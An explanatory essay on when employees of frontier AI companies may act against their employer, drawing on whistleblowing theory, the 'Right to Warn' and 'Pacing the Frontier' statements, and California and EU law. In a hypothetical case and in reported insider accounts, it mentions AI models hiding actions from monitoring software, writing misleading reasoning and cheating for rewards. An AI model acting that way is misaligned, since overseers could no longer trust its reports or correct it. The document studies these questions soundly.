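Berg and his colleagues asked for a pause in their own work, and only in a few kinds of experiment. Their group included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the method, so nobody could dismiss them as rivals or as ignorant. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under suitable containment. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research in America, turned these ideas into rules in 1976.

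No one is known to have broken that pause. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders knew one another. A scientist who ignored the pause would have risked losing grants and the respect of colleagues, and might have struggled to publish the results. Nobody had a billion-dollar product that the pause would delay. Everyone also understood that the pause was meant to give them time to work out how to contain the organisms.

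The flu researchers paused later in the process, after Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had made versions of H5N1 that could pass through the air between ferrets. Both joined the pause, but critics were still arguing about whether anyone should publish the results or repeat the work. Journals published both studies in 2012, before the pause ended. When the researchers ended it in January 2013, they told colleagues in the United States, and those with US funding, to wait until the US government had decided its conditions. The disagreement continued, and in October 2014 the government stopped funding a wider group of such experiments. It lifted that ban in December 2017.

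Both pauses left scientists with much of the control over risks to other people. Asilomar's organisers invited few outsiders. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which thought its residents should have a say, imposed its own temporary halt on some of Harvard's planned work. But public funding gave the scientists' promises some backing, because an agency that objected to a laboratory's work could stop funding it.

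Like these fields, frontier AI has only a few leading developers, whose chief executives can speak to one another. But it has no common funder, and developers that hold back could lose customers as well as prestige. Outsiders also can't easily see a training run. Cloud companies and chip suppliers are the nearest thing to the NIH, because a developer can't train a frontier model without their computers. However, they profit from the training, and no government has told them to refuse.

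## When may an employee act against the company's judgement?

A company can decide to hold back its own model. An employee who thinks it should can only argue for that, stop working on the model or tell somebody outside the company. Richard De George thought engineers should usually leave decisions about acceptable risk to others, but he allowed them to blow the whistle in some cases. Most discussions of the subject still begin with his conditions for doing so.

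### Six ways to disagree

An employee's options differ in how much of the decision they take out of the employer's hands:

| What the employee does | Effect on the company's decision | Who learns confidential information |
|---|---|---|
| Objects internally | Managers still decide | Nobody outside |
| Refuses a task | Managers have to find someone else | Nobody outside |
| Resigns | The company loses the employee's work for good | Nobody outside |
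| Resigns publicly | Outsiders may put pressure on the company | Usually nobody outside |
| Reports to a regulator | Officials can examine the decision | Officials |
| Goes to the press | Everyone can judge it, and the employee can't take the disclosure back | Everyone |

These steps aren't ordered by how much the employee stands to lose. A researcher who quietly resigns may give up shares worth millions, while one who anonymously calls a journalist loses nothing if nobody finds out.

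Refusing a task needs little justification, because the company can usually give the work to someone else. It needs more if the employee is one of very few people who can do the work, or if the task is watching for accidents and stopping suddenly would leave other people in danger. If the people who worry most about a model resign rather than refuse a task, the company loses the staff most likely to object next time, and their replacements will probably worry less.

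The last two options are whistleblowing. Writing directly to a board member without the authority to do so can also be whistleblowing, according to the definition in *Whistleblowing* (Oxford University Press). The *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (2022) notes that going to the media raises more ethical questions than reporting internally or to the authorities.

The unilateralist's curse is one reason for employees to be cautious about going to the press. Suppose 200 employees see an alarming test result, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that the public must see it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Loyalty, contracts and fear of dismissal make the real chance much lower, but they also deter people who are right. Still, a regulator can look into a mistaken report and drop it, whereas nobody can withdraw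 a secret once a newspaper has printed it. An employee should therefore normally go to a regulator first, if there is a competent one.

### De George's five conditions

De George offered his conditions as "a rule of thumb" for workers in large corporations who want to go public about the safety of a product. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes them. Going public is morally permissible if:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
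2. The employees have told their superiors about their concerns.
3. If their immediate superiors did not satisfy them, they have exhausted the other channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

It becomes a moral obligation only if two more conditions hold:

4. The employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the employee is right and the company's policy is wrong.
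5. There is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

The second and third conditions give the company a chance to fix the problem, or to show the employee that there isn't one. Another reason for them is that whistleblowing harms people. Novakovic (2023) points out in *Corporate whistleblowing* that a whistleblower breaks a promise of confidentiality and may cause innocent colleagues to lose their jobs. The last two conditions protect the employee, who shouldn't have to ruin their career on weak evidence or for no result.

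De George's demand for "strong evidence" of success is very strict, since hardly anyone can know how the public or the government will react to a disclosure. The version in TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* is easier to meet because it requires only good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm without unreasonable downsides. It also lets employees skip some internal channels when using them all would be too dangerous for themselves or others.

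A Ford engineer with the results of the Pinto's crash tests could have met the fourth condition. AI employees often have nothing so clear.

### A researcher whose colleagues disagree

Suppose Nadia tests models for an AI company. In 12 of 400 trials, a new model hides some of its actions from the software that monitors it. Nadia thinks releasing the model would create a 5% chance of a disaster that kills 5,000 people within a year. Her colleagues have read the same transcripts and think the model was confused, not deceptive, so they put the chance at 0.1%. No law forbids the release, and the company's safety framework allows it. The chief executive decides to release the model with some extra monitoring.

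De George's first condition concerns harm that a product *will* do. It was almost certain that some people would burn in Pintos, and the main doubt was how many. Nadia estimates a 5% chance of the disaster she fears, so on a literal reading she fails the condition. It seems more sensible to count a serious risk of harm, but then employees who object to nearly any frontier release would meet the condition. Nadia's estimate implies 250 expected deaths, and even her colleagues' estimate implies five, which would still be serious for an ordinary product.

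Nadia meets the second condition by telling her manager, and can meet the third by going to the board if there is time before the release. But her managers did give her a fair hearing: they read the transcripts, asked other experts and came to a different view. De George's wording doesn't distinguish this from a case in which managers suppress a warning, although suppression gives an employee a much better reason to go outside the company.

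She does not meet the fourth condition. Her documents prove that the model hid its actions in 12 trials, but an impartial expert could read them and still agree with her colleagues about the chance of disaster. De George also requires evidence that the company's policy is wrong. Whether it is wrong depends partly on how much risk is worth accepting, and transcripts can't settle that question.

She probably fails the fifth as well. The company might release the model anyway, and a rival a few months behind might soon release one like it. Publishing the full transcripts could even show other people how to make a model evade monitoring.

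So if the first condition covers risks, Nadia may go public but has no duty to. This is slightly odd, because none of the three conditions for permission requires evidence. A colleague with a wild theory who had complained all the way up to the board would be just as free to go public.

Kumar and Santoro set a better minimum in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*: whistleblowers should not disclose anything they know to be false or lack adequate evidence for. They are writing about government secrets, but their rule works for companies too. Nadia could follow it by describing what the model did, presenting the 5% as her own estimate, and saying that her colleagues disagree.

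Kumar and Santoro also answer the political theorist Rahul Sagar, who argues that insiders have only part of the relevant information and can't foresee all the consequences of a disclosure. They reply that this is true of every decision made under uncertainty, and that evidence of a crime or a gross violation of rights can outweigh this concern. Nadia has no such evidence, and her chief executive may know about a safeguard that she has never seen, so Sagar's objection still largely applies to her.

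Sagar also complains that nobody elected or appointed the leaker. This weakens Nadia's case less, because nobody elected her employer either. Kumar and Santoro think a disclosure can appeal to citizens' judgement without replacing it. If Nadia publishes her findings, other people can decide what to make of them, whereas the company decides for them if it releases the model. She would impose her own view of acceptable risk only if she did something like sabotage the model.

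Her case would be far stronger if the company had announced that its tests found no attempts to evade monitoring. She could use her documents to show that this was false, whatever anyone thought about the chance of a disaster, and the company could easily correct it. An employee whose fear is disputed should therefore check whether the company has also made a false statement or broken a promise. But a company may have been honest and kept its promises, and everyone involved may still have accepted far too much risk. De George's conditions for a duty are least helpful in that situation.

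### Davis's paradoxes

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, the philosopher Michael Davis (1996) argued that De George's account, which Davis called the standard theory, didn't fit what real whistleblowers do. He described three conflicts between the theory and the facts, and wrote that the exceptions seemed to "swamp the rule".

The first is the paradox of burden. We usually think people must prevent harm to strangers when they can do so with little sacrifice, as when a passer-by can pull a child out of a shallow pond. Whistleblowing usually requires a larger sacrifice. Novakovic describes Jeff Morris, who spent five years trying to get the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and a regulator to act against financial planners who had given elderly customers harmful advice. He went to the media in 2013. The bank fired him, his family left under the financial strain, and he developed post-traumatic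 stress disorder. A duty to prevent harm when it takes little sacrifice can't explain why anyone would be obliged to sacrifice that much.

The paradox of missing harm is that some whistleblowers have no harm left to prevent. Davis's main example is Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who had opposed launching *Challenger*. When he testified to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, the seven astronauts were already dead, and his testimony prevented only a false official record. A false record is wrong, but calling it a serious harm uses the word "harm" very loosely.

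Davis's third paradox, the paradox of failure, is that whistleblowers seldom stop the harm they warn about. If they could have foreseen this, the fifth condition implies that they had no duty to speak. Morris did better than most, since his disclosures led to the planners losing their jobs and helped bring about a national inquiry into the industry. But he couldn't have had strong evidence of that beforehand, after five years in which almost nothing had worked.

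### Complicity as the source of the duty

Davis proposed that whistleblowers have a duty to speak because they are involved in a wrong, whether or not they can prevent harm. Kenyon, in *Repercussions and responsibility*, sets out his six conditions. In slightly simpler words, employees must reveal what they know if:

1. They know it because of their work for the organisation.
2. They belong to the organisation voluntarily.
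3. They believe that it is doing something morally wrong.
4. They believe that their work contributes to the wrong, which will probably continue unless they speak.
5. They have good reasons for both of these beliefs.
6. Both beliefs are true.

This account avoids the three paradoxes fairly well. People may have to make a large sacrifice to stop taking part in a wrong, even if they needn't make it to rescue a stranger. Lying to a commission is wrong even if it injures no one, and an employee can stop taking part in the lie without expecting to change the company.

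Resigning may free an accountant from the duty, because their contribution ends when they leave, but it works less well for a researcher who trained a model that is still running. How much someone owes should also depend on their role. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* makes this point about public officials, who don't all have the same power to resist an unjust practice.

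Complicity theory suits AI in one respect. If it is wrong to expose people to a chance of catastrophe without a good justification, the wrong occurs at the release, so Nadia doesn't have to show that the catastrophe will follow or predict the effect of speaking out. But she does have to be right that the release is unjustified. Her colleagues think it is justified, and under the sixth condition she has no duty if they are correct. The theory doesn't resolve that disagreement, and she can't find out who is correct before she has to choose.

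In *On complicity theory*, Kline (2006) defends De George's account. He thinks the paradoxes come from misunderstanding it or misreading famous cases such as *Challenger* and the Pinto. Boisjoly's testimony does seem to fit the ordinary sense of preventing harm, because an honest account of why the joint failed could help protect crews on later flights.

Kline's main objection is that complicity theory can't explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers, even though disclosures can damage a company's reputation, put its employees out of work and lose its shareholders money. The public accepts this harm because it wants to hear about dangers in time, not because it wants engineers to have a clean conscience. This is a strong objection to complicity theory as a basis for law, since the public needs warnings from outside evaluators who may have had no part in creating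 a danger as much as it needs them from employees. The theory still works as an account of what an employee personally owes, and it explains better than De George's why the person who built a dangerous system should feel more pressure to speak than someone who happened to read about it.

In *The Morality of Whistleblowing*, Hoffman and Schwartz (2015) returned to De George's view more than thirty years after he first set it out. By then, American law protected many more corporate whistleblowers. His third condition, that the employee first warn every level of management, now looks too strict. If a company has reason to hide a problem and an official will take a report in confidence, warning management first mainly gives the company time to prepare.

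In *Theories of whistleblowing*, Ceva and Bocchiola (2019) distinguish views that treat whistleblowing as an extraordinary last resort from views that treat it as an ordinary duty through which an organisation corrects itself, and they suggest using both. At an AI company, reporting a bad test result to a safety officer or an embedded evaluator could be an ordinary part of the job, while giving confidential transcripts to a newspaper would remain exceptional. As such reports become more routine, employees should need to go to the press less often.

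Employees also differ greatly in how much they stand to lose by speaking out. Kenyon argues that people with more privilege have a greater duty to blow the whistle because they are likely to suffer less for it. She focuses mostly on race, sex and income, but the principle extends easily to AI companies. A co-founder with a fortune can survive being fired, while a junior researcher whose visa depends on the job may have to leave the country. It would be unfair to expect the same sacrifice from both, and the co-founder is also more likely to be listened to.

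### From the "Right to Warn" to "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of AI companies began to organise around these problems in 2024. That May, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after a public outcry. In June, thirteen people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously.

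They wanted AI companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way of reaching the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who made confidential information public after other channels had failed. Trying other channels first is close to De George's third condition. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. The danger Nadia fears is not illegal either, so these laws may not protect her.

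Other employees have left. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported in February that staff from several companies were quitting in protest or going public with their fears. A public resignation is good evidence that someone is worried, since they give up their job, but outsiders can't tell whether the worry is justified without details.

The largest statement so far, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on 28 July 2026. Its 1,134 signatories, who soon numbered 1,171, were employees of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the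 frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

It is hard to call this dissent when Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety all signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. A junior employee at either company probably risked very little by signing. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down". John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

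The statement's effects are hard to separate from those of the Hugging Face attack, which happened the same month. A source told Axios that the attack had started a broader shift in how AI companies thought about building larger models safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). By mid-September the heads of the four biggest American developers had endorsed a slower pace, but the White House accord later that month reportedly did not include the international effort the employees had requested.

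### What employees told Axios in November

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, but not all of them necessarily want to stop a release, and some work outside the companies. No published survey shows how common the view is.

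The sources gave two main technical reasons. The first is that more capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning. The second is that researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems. Others want to stop training new models altogether, and a third proposal is to keep the strongest models for internal use.

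Several employees feared that executives would put profit first or no longer understood how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic is right about internal models, since the Hugging Face attack came from a test inside OpenAI. This also weakens any assurance that the public is protected as long as a model stays unreleased.

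By De George's conditions, the sources' disclosure to the press was unusual, because they gave Mills mostly a description of their colleagues' opinions and few documents that an impartial observer could check. Their account shows that people who work with these models disagree about whether anyone can control them, though it would not establish that the models are dangerous. The public had reason to know about this disagreement, because a company's assurance that a model is safe means less if many of its own researchers don't believe it.

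It isn't clear that the article changed either company's plans. Anthropic's spokesperson had already cited a delay in pre-training six days before Amodei explained it publicly, so the delay can't have been a response to the story. Staff may have helped bring about the delay by objecting internally, the mildest option on the list. If so, outsiders would have had no way of knowing that the objections worked.

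### Who the law protects

Most whistleblowers seem to act for moral reasons. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found moral motives in at least 87% of its cases. Fourteen of the thirty whistleblowers faced social deterrents, thirteen faced the threat of retaliation, and twelve doubted that anyone would act on what they said. These figures are probably too low, because the evidence was often unclear. For example, only 17 cases had clear evidence of whether the person doubted that anyone would act, and 12 of those 17 people did. The study also covers only people who spoke up, so it can't show how many others stayed silent because of the same fears.

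California's SB 53 tries to reduce the fear of retaliation. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, explain that it protects some people much better than others:

| Who makes the report | The company broke SB 53 or misled people about catastrophic risk | The company is creating a catastrophic risk but has broken no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Employee responsible for serious safety incidents | Protected | Protected |
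| Any other employee | Protected | Not protected |
| Contractor | Arguable | Arguable at best |
| Outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected |

The protection covers reports inside the company, to California's attorney general or to a federal authority, but not to a newspaper. Large developers must also give these safety employees an internal channel for anonymous reports and update them on what happens to those reports.

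Nadia's job is to assess dangerous behaviour, so she probably belongs in the first row. To be protected, she would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. This is much easier to meet than De George's fourth condition, because she can have reasonable cause to believe something her colleagues reject. The law also doesn't require her to warn the board first. An engineer who read the same transcripts, but whose job was to make the model faster, would not have this protection for reporting the danger.

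The law's definition of catastrophic risk narrows the protection further, because it counts only very large harm from a single incident. A researcher who expected a model to cause thousands of separate frauds would not have this protection, however good the evidence.

The lack of protection for outside evaluators is becoming more serious. According to Ganz and Koch, legislators removed protection for them from SB 53 at the last minute, and companies can use non-disclosure agreements to stop them from warning a regulator or the public. METR and Apollo Research now work inside the leading companies, where they may be the first people without a stake in a release to see a danger. Their freedom to tell anyone about it depends largely on contracts the companies negotiated.

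The officials who receive a report also have to understand it. In a survey of frontier AI employees by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that Koch founded, every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch do not say how many people answered, and employees who respond to such a survey may be unusually worried. Still, the attorney general's office seems to accept that it has a problem, since it has announced that it is hiring an AI expert.

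Federal law protects employees in a few cases. Those at listed companies, which now include Anthropic, are protected if they report that their employer is defrauding shareholders. That could help someone who knows that a company has lied to investors about a model's safety, but not someone who merely thinks the company has accepted too much risk. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety from AI, even if the company has broken no law.

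Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have proposed a different bill, the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes it as essentially a national version of the Californian and New York rules on safety frameworks and incident reports. Ganz and Koch warned that an earlier federal proposal to suspend state AI laws would have taken away insiders' ability to speak up. A national law that replaced California's could do the same if it lacked its own whistleblower protection.

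The European Union's general whistleblower rules protect a wider group of people, covering contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff. In some cases, such as an imminent danger to the public, they also protect people who go to the press. Since August 2026, the rules have applied to reports that a company has broken the AI Act. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, also runs a confidential reporting channel.

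These rules still require a suspected breach of the law, but that is less of an obstacle in Europe. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, so Nadia could argue that her company broke the law by accepting the risk without adequate reasons. However, European countries enforce the ban on retaliation through their own courts, which may not be able to help a researcher whom a Californian company fires in San Francisco. SB 53 doesn't protect reports to foreign regulators either. She would have better protection against losing her job if she reported to California's attorney general instead, but SB 53 doesn't give the attorney general the power to stop a release just because it is too dangerous.
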